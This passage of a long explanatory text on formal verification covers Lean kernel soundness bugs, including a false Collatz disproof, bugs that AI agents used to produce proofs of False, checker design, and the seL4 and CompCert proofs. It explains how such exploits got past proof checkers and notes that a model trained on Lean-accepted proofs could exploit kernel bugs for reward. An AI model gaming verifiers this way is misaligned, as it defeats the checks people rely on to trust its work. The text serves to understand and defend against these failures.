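  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

To generate the recursor for `Tree`, the kernel has to look inside `List`. It makes a temporary copy of `List` whose elements are trees, and checks `Tree` and the copy as two types that refer to each other. Then it generates the recursors and replaces every occurrence of the copy with `List Tree`.

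`List` has one parameter, the type of its elements, and the copy mentions it because lists contain elements. Other types have phantom parameters, which do not occur in anything their constructors store. For example, a type `Box A n` could store a value of type `A` and use the number `n` only as a label. A copy of `Box Tree 7` would mention `Tree` but not 7, so the kernel, which checked only the copy, would not have checked the 7.

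One could therefore put an ill-typed expression in that position. After the kernel restored the original type, the expression was part of an accepted definition. The rest of the kernel relies on accepted definitions being well typed, so one could derive False from this one. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments too.

Typing such a definition into a Lean file produces an error because the elaborator, which is outside the trusted base, checks the arguments first. The kernel lacked this check. Kumar's proof bypassed the elaborator by using a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes the file, to send the definition directly to the kernel.

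### Why the second checker did not help

nanoda does check the arguments of phantom parameters, but it had a different bug. A projection is an expression that extracts one component of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, and it names the kind of structure it applies to. nanoda did not compare this name with the actual type of the value. Kumar's proof put an expression that exploited this bug in the one place that Lean's kernel did not check.

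Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it, so the proof passed only a week-old version. De Moura discusses the timing in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two bugs were discovered so close together because models had become strong enough to find them.

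### From False to every other statement

Once False has a proof, every statement has one. In natural deduction this is the rule ⊥E. In the sequent calculus, it takes a cut and a weakening:

```
  ⇒ ⊥       ⊥ ⇒
  -------------- cut
        ⇒
     ------- weakening
       ⇒ A
```

Since A can be any proposition, the same bug could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as easily as its negation. In Lean, False is an inductive type with no constructors. Defining a function on an inductive type requires a case for each constructor, so a function from False to any proposition can be defined without any cases.

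Brossard used the bug to prove 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. One could prove just as easily that any program meets its specification. He advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical verification to recheck their proofs with the repaired kernel.

### Errors in a logic and errors in a program

Girard's 1972 contradiction came from an error in a logic. If the rules allow a type of all types, every correct checker for those rules will accept a proof of False. The error can only be fixed by changing the rules, and some theorems may then no longer be provable.

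Lean's rules forbade a step in the false Collatz disproof, but the kernel failed to enforce them. De Moura's postmortem calls the error "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The fix did not change the logic, so every proof that followed the rules is still valid.

This distinction requires written rules to compare the program with, and Lean's rules for inductive types are incomplete. Carneiro writes that little work has gone into defining what a declaration of such a type should generate. Where no rule exists, the kernel's behaviour is the only definition, so one cannot call it wrong. That problem does not arise with the Collatz disproof, because it broke the basic rule that a function's argument must have the right type.

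### Other false proofs in 2026

In March 2026, researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. They cautioned that experts had not given the model equal hints for the two systems, so the result does not show that Lean's kernel was safer.

Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug on 22 July, six days before the Collatz report. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not check certain definitions for leftover variables. Such a variable amounts to an assumption that no step has discharged. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

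The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes further kernel bugs, which the developers fixed in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one that the company's internal models had found. The kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it also treated a and c as equal, even where a direct comparison would have failed. This was logically correct, but it made the kernel's results depend on the order of comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this to produce two proofs of False. At least one worked by making the kernel generate a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed. The kernel used to install the recursors it generated without rechecking them, but it now checks them.

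Another August bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that some number is less than 10 might use 3, and another might use 5. If the number could be extracted from such a proof, 3 would equal 5, so the kernel blocks this extraction for propositions. But when the kernel could not fully evaluate an expression's type, the test returned "not a proposition", and the restriction no longer applied.

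In September, a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared that did not involve a kernel error. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled code of a function that extracts part of a string. Given a request for a single byte at an extremely large position, the definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The kernel could prove the first result, and `native_decide` accepted the second. Together they imply that a non-empty string is empty, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The editor showed blue check marks, but the axiom report listed an extra axiom from `native_decide`.

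### Checking an exported proof

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from people or AI systems that may be dishonest. The user supplies a trusted file with the statement to be proved. The tool runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data, and compares them with the trusted statement. A kernel then checks the data in a separate process. None of the untrusted file's code runs in that process, so it cannot change the notation or tamper with the kernel's memory.

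This procedure stops an exploit of the bug from 22 July, but it did not stop the Collatz proof, because the bad definition was data and survived the export. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five repaired soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected users of comparator who did not also run an external checker.

### Several independent checkers

De Moura's postmortem defends the use of several checkers. Getting the proof past both Lean and nanoda required two distinct bugs, and up-to-date versions of the two programs would have rejected it. nanoda also rejects both exploits that OpenAI's agent produced. It does not use Lean's runtime, so a memory error there did not affect it. An attacker could have extended that error into a proof of False on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.

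However, nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions, because it had the same bug. lean4lean, Carneiro's checker written in Lean, probably did not have that bug. But it did have the one behind the Collatz proof, because Carneiro had based its treatment of inductive types on the official kernel.

The checks that expose a false proof therefore vary from case to case:

| Error in Lean | Month of fix or report | A check that exposes the false proof |
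|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables | July | Exporting the proof with comparator |
| Unchecked phantom arguments (Collatz) | July | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Comparisons that depend on their order | August | nanoda |
| Wrong answer to "is this a proposition?" | August | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Mismatch in compiled string code (Fermat) | September | The axiom report |

A second checker gives good protection against honest mistakes, since they are unlikely to trigger bugs in both programs, but someone searching for a false proof can combine bugs on purpose. According to the notes on version 4.32.2, the Collatz bug made this particularly easy. Lean's kernel ignored one part of the proof, so an attacker could fill that part with whatever triggered a bug in the other checker.

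### Smaller kernels and what they give up

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, blames the amount of code in Lean's kernel. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* he concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But the kernel of a system for higher-order logic needs no code for nested inductive types, and HOL Light's is only about 500 lines long. When a user defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel builds it from simpler objects and proves, using the kernel's rules, that it has the expected properties. If that program omits a check, the proof fails and the user gets no definition.

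This design would have prevented the Collatz bug, and Lean 3 was closer to it than Lean 4 is. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones outside the kernel. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in that kernel during its release history. Lean 4 moved the translation into the kernel to make it faster. Lean 3's record is evidence for Paulson's view, although nobody attacked Lean 3 with the AI models of 2026.

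Defenders of richer kernels reply that the additional code makes proofs shorter and the logic more expressive. Lean's kernel can do a long calculation in one proof step, while HOL Light needs an inference for every step of the calculation. Higher-order logic also cannot directly express types that depend on values.

Breitner is working on a way to keep some of these advantages. His program lean-inductive-models translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms, so that a checker can test the result without trusting the kernel's more complicated code. It catches both exploits from OpenAI's agent.

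Small kernels also have bugs. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) reports that almost all the known implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involve renaming variables. For example, ∀x ∃y (y ≠ x) is true of numbers, but carelessly substituting y for x gives ∃y (y ≠ y), which is false. A correct program first renames the bound y to z, which gives ∃z (z ≠ y).

Isabelle's best-known failure let a devious user hide a circular definition and prove 1 = 0 from it. In *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics* (2018), a mailing-list discussion, Paulson said that he did not count this as a soundness bug, because users should take responsibility for their definitions. That is reasonable if the user is an honest mathematician, but it doesn't help someone who receives a proof from an untrusted program. Kubota quotes a broader warning from the Isabelle developer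 Makarius Wenzel, who wrote in 2016 that none of the LCF-style provers had been completely correct in recent decades.

### Checkers with a proof of correctness

One can also prove that the checker is correct. Candle, which Kumar and three colleagues presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct. They wrote it in CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler is also verified, so the guarantee extends to the machine code. Candle avoids the Collatz bug for two separate reasons. Its logic has no built-in nested types, and its kernel has been proved to follow the rules. But Candle checks higher-order logic, so it cannot check a Lean proof unless someone translates it first.

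Because of Gödel's theorem, HOL Light cannot prove its own logic consistent, but Harrison found two ways around this. He proved the full logic consistent using an extra axiom about sets, and he used the ordinary logic to prove the consistency of a weaker version, which lacks the axiom that an infinite set exists. Although mathematicians need infinite sets, the second proof still rules out bugs in variable renaming, because those bugs lead to contradictions with or without that axiom.

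Carneiro has proved that lean4lean's main functions for inferring and comparing types are correct. His paper lists inductive types, projections and the function that adds new definitions among the unfinished parts. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited Lean's treatment of inductive types and nanoda's treatment of projections, and Carneiro's proof did not yet cover either feature.

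Anyone completing the proof would have had to deal with the missing check, and the project has exposed a bug in this way before. Lean's kernel stored a 20-bit number with each expression to indicate whether it contained certain variables. If the number did not fit, the program printed an error and continued with zero, which means "no variables". Carneiro found the problem when he could not prove this code correct. He then worked backwards to a contradiction, using an expression with 2²⁴ nested operations, which no ordinary test would include. Lean's developers fixed the bug after his report, but Carneiro writes that the fix does not solve every problem he identified.

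### Proofs that nobody reads

In December 2025, Rute (2025) warned on Lean's discussion forum that an AI system might exploit a quirk of Lean, or even a soundness bug, to make a bad proof look believable, though he added that this had been rare so far. Brossard quotes de Moura's reaction to the Collatz case: "This is going to keep happening." Companies also train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, so a model that exploits a kernel bug during training gets the same reward as one that finds a valid proof.

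The longer a proof is, the more we depend on the kernel to check it. On 20 July, five days before Kumar's publication, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a map given by polynomials has a polynomial inverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he found it with Claude Fable 5 and that several mathematicians have verified it. The counterexample is a single map in three variables, which one can check by calculating a determinant and showing that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified it in Isabelle, whose kernel shares no code with Lean's. A bug in Lean could hardly have misled anyone about this result.

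Longer AI-written proofs may also come with an explanation for human readers. The company Axiom Math's system translates a problem into Lean and searches for a proof, sometimes for about 24 hours without help. Mathematicians then write an article to accompany the formal proof. Five journals had accepted such work by May 2026, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

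Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote, is 13 million lines long. Unlike the false disproof in September, it is a real proof, and mathematicians have known since the 1990s that the theorem is true. But nobody can read 13 million lines to look for one definition that exploits a kernel bug, so confidence in the proof comes from the checkers and from reading the final statement. A false proof in such a project would also attract less suspicion than Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture did, because experts don't look for a trick in a proof of something they already believe. Claims that a program is correct are usually ones that people already believe.

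## The seL4 kernel: an operating system core proved to match its specification

The sorting function from *Software Foundations* returns a new list and changes nothing else, so an ordinary formula can state that it is correct. But an operating system consists mostly of commands that change memory, and a formula such as x = 3 can be true before a command and false after it. Proofs about such programs need statements that relate memory before a command to memory after it.

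### Hoare triples

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced such statements in 1969. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds when the command C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true, where := assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left.

One derives triples by rules, as in Gentzen's calculi:

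```
 ------------------------ assignment
  {Q(e)}  x := e  {Q(x)}

  {P} C {R}     {R} D {Q}
 ------------------------- sequence
       {P} C; D {Q}

  {P ∧ b} C {Q}     {P ∧ ¬b} D {Q}
 ---------------------------------- conditional
     {P} if b then C else D {Q}

       {I ∧ b} C {I}
 --------------------------- loop
  {I} while b do C {I ∧ ¬b}

  P → P′     {P′} C {Q′}     Q′ → Q
 ----------------------------------- consequence
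             {P} C {Q}
```

The assignment rule works backwards. For a property to hold of x after x := e, it must hold of e beforehand. To get x = 4 after x := x + 1, we need x + 1 = 4 beforehand, which means x = 3.

The sequence rule joins two proofs through a shared middle condition, R, which C guarantees and D relies on. R does not appear in the rule's conclusion, just as a lemma does not appear in the conclusion of a cut. In the loop rule, I is an invariant, a condition that each round of the loop preserves. If it holds at the start, it still holds when the loop ends, however many rounds the loop runs. The implications in the consequence rule are ordinary formulas, proved in ordinary logic.

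### A proof about a loop

This program adds up the n numbers in a buffer a, whose elements are a[0] to a[n−1]:

```
i := 0;
s := 0;
while i < n do
  s := s + a[i];
  i := i + 1
```

We want to prove that if n ≥ 0 at the start, then s = a[0] + … + a[n−1] at the end. A suitable invariant is that s contains the sum of the first i elements and i is between 0 and n. To show that the loop body preserves it, we start with the last line below and apply the assignment rule upwards, twice:

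```
{0 ≤ i ≤ n  ∧  s = a[0] + … + a[i−1]  ∧  i < n}
{0 ≤ i+1 ≤ n  ∧  s + a[i] = a[0] + … + a[i]}
    s := s + a[i]
{0 ≤ i+1 ≤ n  ∧  s = a[0] + … + a[i]}
    i := i + 1
{0 ≤ i ≤ n  ∧  s = a[0] + … + a[i−1]}
```

The condition between the two assignments is the middle condition of the sequence rule. The top line contains the invariant and the loop condition, and implies the line below it by arithmetic. The invariant also holds before the first round, when i and s are both 0 and the sum is empty. After the last round, i ≤ n holds but i < n does not, so i = n and s is the sum of the whole buffer.

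The same invariant shows that the program never reads outside the buffer, because 0 ≤ i < n whenever it reads a[i]. If the loop condition were i ≤ n, the program would read one element too many, and the proof would fail because i + 1 ≤ n would no longer follow.

The triple does not guarantee that the loop ends. Proving that requires showing separately that n − i falls by one in every round and never becomes negative. The proof also assumes that s can be arbitrarily large, but a C program might store it in 32 bits and get a wrong result when the sum is too large. A proof about C therefore has to use machine arithmetic.

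Only the invariant required creativity. A program can compute the other conditions by working backwards through the assignments, but the goal does not specify the invariant, just as it does not specify the formula to use in a proof by induction.

### seL4 and its capabilities

The kernel of an operating system, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is the part that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. A fault in it can compromise every program on the machine. Heiser (2026) states in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines. A microkernel keeps only the essentials in the privileged part. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines that provides threads, separate memory for each program, and messages between programs. File systems, networking and device drivers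 run on top of it as ordinary programs.

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a protected token that gives its holder certain rights to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. A program that holds no capability for an object cannot use it.

Most of the work in the seL4 proofs consists of showing that operations preserve invariants. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, explain a typical theorem, which is about exchanging the capabilities c and c′ in two slots, a and b. Slightly simplified, it is this triple:

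```
{no dangling pointers  ∧  c and c′ are valid  ∧  c may go in b  ∧  c′ may go in a}
    cap_swap c a c′ b
{no dangling pointers}
```

A dangling pointer is an address that no longer leads to a valid object. The proof unfolds `cap_swap` into a sequence of smaller commands. A tactic called `wp`, for "weakest precondition", then works backwards through them using lemmas already proved.

### Three levels and the refinement between them

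In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof in Isabelle/HOL that seL4's C code matches its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three levels, which differ in how much they leave open. Choosing the next thread to run is a simple example:

| Level | Lines | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | Any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
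| Executable specification | 13,000 | A search through queues, from the highest priority down |
| C code | 8,700 | The same search, with pointers and linked lists |

A lower level refines a higher one if the higher level allows everything that the lower level can do. To prove this, one defines a relation R between the states of the two levels. For instance, R might relate a set of threads to a linked list that contains the same threads. One then proves that whenever the lower level can step from a state s to s′, and s is related to σ, the higher level can step from σ to some σ′ that is related to s′:

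```
higher level     σ  -------->  σ′
                 |             |
                 R             R
                 |             |
lower level      s  -------->  s′
```

Every run of the lower level then matches a run of the higher one, by induction on the number of steps. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The executable specification does not appear in this final theorem, just as the middle condition does not appear in the conclusion of the sequence rule.

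Refinement makes later proofs easier. If the abstract version of an operation always ends in a state where Q holds, so does the C version, because the abstract version allows every result the C version can produce. One can therefore prove a triple about the short specification and apply it to the C code.

The model also includes the programs that run on seL4 but makes no assumptions about what they do. At any moment, a program may make any system call and change the memory it can access in any way. The theorem therefore holds for all programs, even malicious ones.

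### Why there are no buffer overflows

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a buffer than the buffer can hold and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If an attacker asks a kernel to copy a message and gives a false length, and the kernel doesn't check that length, the excess data might overwrite the record of who has which rights.

The abstract specification defines exactly how a system call encodes its arguments and which error the call returns if they are invalid. It does not allow a system call to overwrite an unrelated object. At the next level, the team proved invariants about the layout of memory, including that objects do not overlap and that every reference in use points to an object of the right type.

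In the C model, memory is only a function from addresses to bytes, so the model can represent an overflow, as it must if the proof is to rule one out. Each pointer access requires a proof that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned. If an incorrect length made the C code overwrite a neighbouring object, the resulting state would match no state that the specification allows, and the refinement proof would fail.

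seL4's *What the Proof Implies* therefore lists the absence of buffer overflows as a by-product of the proof, along with the absence of null pointer errors, memory leaks and arithmetic overflows.

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their theorem shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is much shorter and simpler than the code, and that whole classes of bugs cannot occur in it. The specification can still describe behaviour that users don't want.

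### What the proof cost and what it found

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, the language of individual processor instructions. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C, because the proof left out 1,200 lines that run only at startup. The proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years, 9 of which went into general tools and libraries. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

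Use in student projects and early work on another processor had already revealed 16 defects in the C code. Verification found 144 more. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many of these could crash the kernel or open a security hole. One defect involved the interrupt controller, which returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code checked for that value, but one place checked for NULL.

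Any change to the code can require changes to the proof. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change introduced capabilities that seL4 creates during a call and deletes after one use. It affected less than 5% of the code but took about a year to verify, because it broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on.

By 2015 the proofs had grown to about 500,000 lines, and Heiser puts them at well over a million in 2026. He writes that the proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Splitting a system into independent modules reduces this effort, but the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

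The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Developers have found defects in unverified configurations and in every kind of code or hardware behaviour that the proofs assume to be correct. This record comes from the project itself, but it is consistent with the proof being correct.

### Security and the compiled program

The 2009 theorem did not show that the specification is secure, but later proofs established three security properties. Integrity means a program cannot change data without authorisation, confidentiality means it cannot learn information without authorisation, and availability means it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources.

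Confidentiality is harder to prove because a Hoare triple about a single run cannot express it. The proof must compare two runs that differ only in a secret and show that the observer sees the same thing in both. Refinement does not automatically preserve this property. The abstract specification allows seL4 to run any runnable thread next, so code that based the choice on a bit of someone's password would satisfy the specification while leaking the bit. For a long time, the confidentiality proof required a fixed schedule compiled into the kernel. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced a verified way to switch schedules while the system runs.

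The original proof also assumed that the C compiler was correct. Separate tools now prove that the compiled program behaves the same as the C code. If the compiler makes a mistake that changes the program's behaviour, this proof fails, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Two of these tools, the automatic solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than Isabelle.

### What the proofs assume

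seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains in the trusted base:

- The hardware works as the model describes. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory is outside the proof.
- About 340 lines of assembly on Arm are correct, mainly code for entering and leaving the kernel. So is the code that manages the processor's caches.
- The startup code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct initial state.
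- The team has identified all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. Isabelle checks those conditions but cannot tell whether one is missing.
- No device misuses direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor's protection.
- For confidentiality only, information leaks through no channel missing from the model. The model leaves out timing, although a program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long its own memory accesses take.

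The proofs also depend on Isabelle and on the consistency of higher-order logic. The seL4 project considers errors in either much less likely than problems with the assumptions above. Attackers have little use for a bug in Isabelle as long as the people who write the proofs are honest, whereas a faulty driver can misuse DMA by accident.

Work continues on "time protection", which aims to close timing channels, but its verification is unfinished. The programme of the seL4 (2026) summit in September included a progress report on the work.

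### Which versions have proofs in 2026

The proofs apply to particular combinations of processor and settings. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with Proofcraft's later announcements and, for the compiled program on RISC-V, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
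| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, complete since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | Yes, since June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Time budgets limit how much processor time a program may use. For example, a network driver might get at most 2 microseconds in every 10. Time budgets are part of seL4's version for mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical tasks share a processor.

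All these proofs are for a kernel that runs on a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

### AI systems and the seL4 proofs

Researchers have used seL4 to test how well language models write proofs about software. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with about 7 billion weights, that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. Another group, He and colleagues, combined a small trained model with Isabelle's automatic tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in their test.

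These experiments use theorems that people had already stated and proved, with supporting lemmas available. They therefore do not measure whether a model can find the right invariants to prove. But they also understate what current systems can do. He and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove the theorem about `cap_swap`, but both models are now well behind the best.

Larger projects suggest that proof length is no longer much of an obstacle. Traytel (2026) reports in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* that Claude wrote over 100,000 lines of Isabelle in three weeks to prove a theorem in financial mathematics. That is half the length of the 2009 seL4 proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof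 Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that wrote roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean about the messaging app Signal's code. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules.

It is unclear how much AI systems help to maintain the official seL4 proofs. Proofcraft's announcements of the new proofs for 64-bit Arm and RISC-V do not mention AI. One talk at the September summit described AI agents that build and verify systems on top of seL4, a different task from maintaining the kernel's proofs.

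### Running a neural network on seL4

Suppose a car runs a neural network that looks for pedestrians in camera images. The network's program holds capabilities only to read the images, use its own working memory, and send messages to the program that controls the brakes.

If the system meets the proofs' assumptions, the network's program cannot write to the brake controller's memory or use a device it has no capability for. No one has to verify the network, its weights or the library that runs it, because the proofs allow for arbitrary behaviour by programs. If an attacker uses a manipulated image to trigger a bug in the library and take over the program, the attacker gets only the rights the program already had. The program cannot exhaust the kernel's memory, because it has to supply the memory for any object seL4 creates at its request. With time budgets, it also cannot monopolise the processor.

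These guarantees depend on how the engineers set up the system. If they give the network's program write access to the controller's memory, seL4 will allow those writes. On some configurations, a verified program can set up the capabilities at startup from a written description, but people still have to get the description right.

Large networks also usually run on graphics processors or similar chips, which use DMA. A driver that lets such a chip write anywhere in memory can break the isolation. Many computers have hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers it.

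Heiser reports that the Chinese carmaker NIO has installed seL4 in commercial electric cars since 2024. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited attendees to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

The proofs do not cover whether the network's outputs are correct. If the network misclassifies a pedestrian as a lamp post and sends the brake controller a message that the road is clear, seL4 delivers that message unaltered, as its specification requires.

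## CompCert and lean-zip: two verified programs under random testing

seL4's first proof assumed that the C compiler was correct, and C compilers often have bugs. CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof of its own, written in Rocq. lean-zip is a compression library in Lean, and AI agents wrote both its code and its proofs. Researchers have run large numbers of random tests on both programs, so we can compare what the proofs guarantee with the bugs that turned up.

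### CompCert's theorem

The theorem in the CompCert manual is roughly that if the compiler translates a source program S into a program T without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of T improves on one of the behaviours that the definition of C allows for S.

A program's observable behaviour consists of its input and output operations, whether it stops, and whether it stops normally or with an error. Running time and memory use don't count, so the theorem does not rule out a compiled program that reveals a password through its timing. The words "one of" are necessary because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which parts of some expressions are evaluated. "Improves on" allows for undefined behaviour. If S reads past the end of an array, for instance, neither C nor the theorem restricts what happens next, and CompCert does not fix bugs in S.

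As with seL4's refinement proof, anything proved about every behaviour that C allows for S therefore also holds for T.

### A simulation proof for one pass

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and together the 15 proofs give the theorem. A much simpler pass shows the method. It turns arithmetic into instructions for a machine with a stack, like the compiler in the first published correctness proof, from 1967:

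```
compile(n)      =  push n
compile(x)      =  load x
compile(a + b)  =  compile(a); compile(b); add
```

`push n` puts the number n on top of the stack, `load x` puts the value of the variable x there, and `add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum. We want to prove that for every expression e and every stack, running compile(e) puts the value of e on top of the stack and changes nothing else.

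The proof is by induction on the expression. A number or a variable compiles to one instruction, which puts its value on the stack. For a + b, we assume the claim holds for a and for b. Running compile(a) puts the value of a on the stack, compile(b) puts the value of b above it, and `add` replaces both with their sum. The claim has to cover every stack, not just the empty one, because the value of a is already there when compile(b) starts.

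Whole programs also contain commands, such as x := a + b. This is one step in the source language but several on the machine, which has to compute the sum and then store it. We call a source state and a machine state related if all variables have the same values in both, the stack is empty, and the two programs have reached corresponding points. The proof then shows that the machine can follow every source step and arrive at a related state:

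```
source      σ  ---- x := a + b ---->  σ′
            |                         |
            R                         R
            |                         |
machine     s  -->  -->  -->  ----->  s′
```

In CompCert's proof, the lower level has to match each step of the higher one, which is the reverse of the refinement proof for seL4. This is enough because the machine is deterministic, so its only possible run must be the one that matches the source.

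### Six years of computing time

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported bugs in eleven C compilers, including CompCert. The team found the bugs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

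This comparison only makes sense if each program has exactly one correct output. The programs Csmith generates must therefore avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and their output must not depend on any of 52 kinds of choice that C leaves to the compiler.

In three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Both kinds of error appeared within a few hours in each of the five commercial compilers.

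Many of the bugs were in optimizations, which rewrite code to make it faster. For example, if c₁ < c₂, a compiler may shorten "x = c₁ or x < c₂" to "x < c₂". One version of LLVM applied this rule to "x = 0 or x < −3" because it checked whether 0 < −3 using unsigned arithmetic, in which a 32-bit −3 stands for 4,294,967,293. For x = 0, the original condition is true and the shortened one is false. Verifying this optimization would require proving that the two conditions agree for every x whenever the check succeeds, and the proof would fail.

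CompCert had no bugs of this kind. The errors that Csmith did find in it were elsewhere:

- Six bugs produced wrong code silently, and all were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source text for the verified passes. One made a function return 0 instead of 1 because it mishandled a comparison with −1.
- Two bugs produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. CompCert's formal description of the processor did not mention the limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler, a separate program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected it.
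- A handful of bugs made the compiler crash. The theorem permits this, because it applies only when CompCert produces a program.

The main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, the team could no longer get the development version of CompCert to generate wrong code. Every other compiler they tested generated some.

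This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, because Csmith is designed to find errors in optimizations, the part of CompCert that the proof covers. It is weaker evidence about language features that Csmith did not generate at the time, such as floating-point numbers, recursion and function pointers.

CompCert generates moderately slower code than GCC. On 64-bit ARM processors, its code runs at about 90% of the speed of code compiled with GCC's first optimization level. GCC has higher levels, and CompCert does not yet optimize loops.

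### What CompCert still trusts

By the CompCert manual's estimate, the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. They leave out assembling and linking, among other parts. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what else has to be correct.

A tool called the extractor translates CompCert from Rocq into the programming language OCaml, and an ordinary compiler turns the OCaml code into an executable program. The trusted base includes both tools and Rocq's kernel, in which people have found about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that an honest developer would accidentally trigger a kernel bug in just the way needed to justify a faulty optimization.

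CompCert also calls some OCaml functions that have not been proved correct. The most important is the register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage locations. CompCert can check the allocator's answers, so they serve as certificates and CompCert does not depend on the allocator being correct.

Even an untrusted function can cause trouble, though. In Rocq, as in mathematics, f(x) always equals f(x), but an OCaml function can keep a counter and return a different number on every call. Monniaux and Boulmé construct a small program that compares the results of two calls to such a function. The comparison is provably "true" in Rocq, but the running program gives "false". They think CompCert is unlikely to go wrong in this way, but write that this is not obviously impossible.

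The theorem also depends on a formal definition of C, which people have to compare with an official standard written in English. CompCert once misapplied the standard's rules about variables with the same name. In the program that exposed the error, a global array called t has three elements. The main function declares its own t with four elements and, on the same line, an array s the same size as t. Under the standard, the size of s depends on the inner t and should be 4, but CompCert used the outer t and gave s a size of 3.

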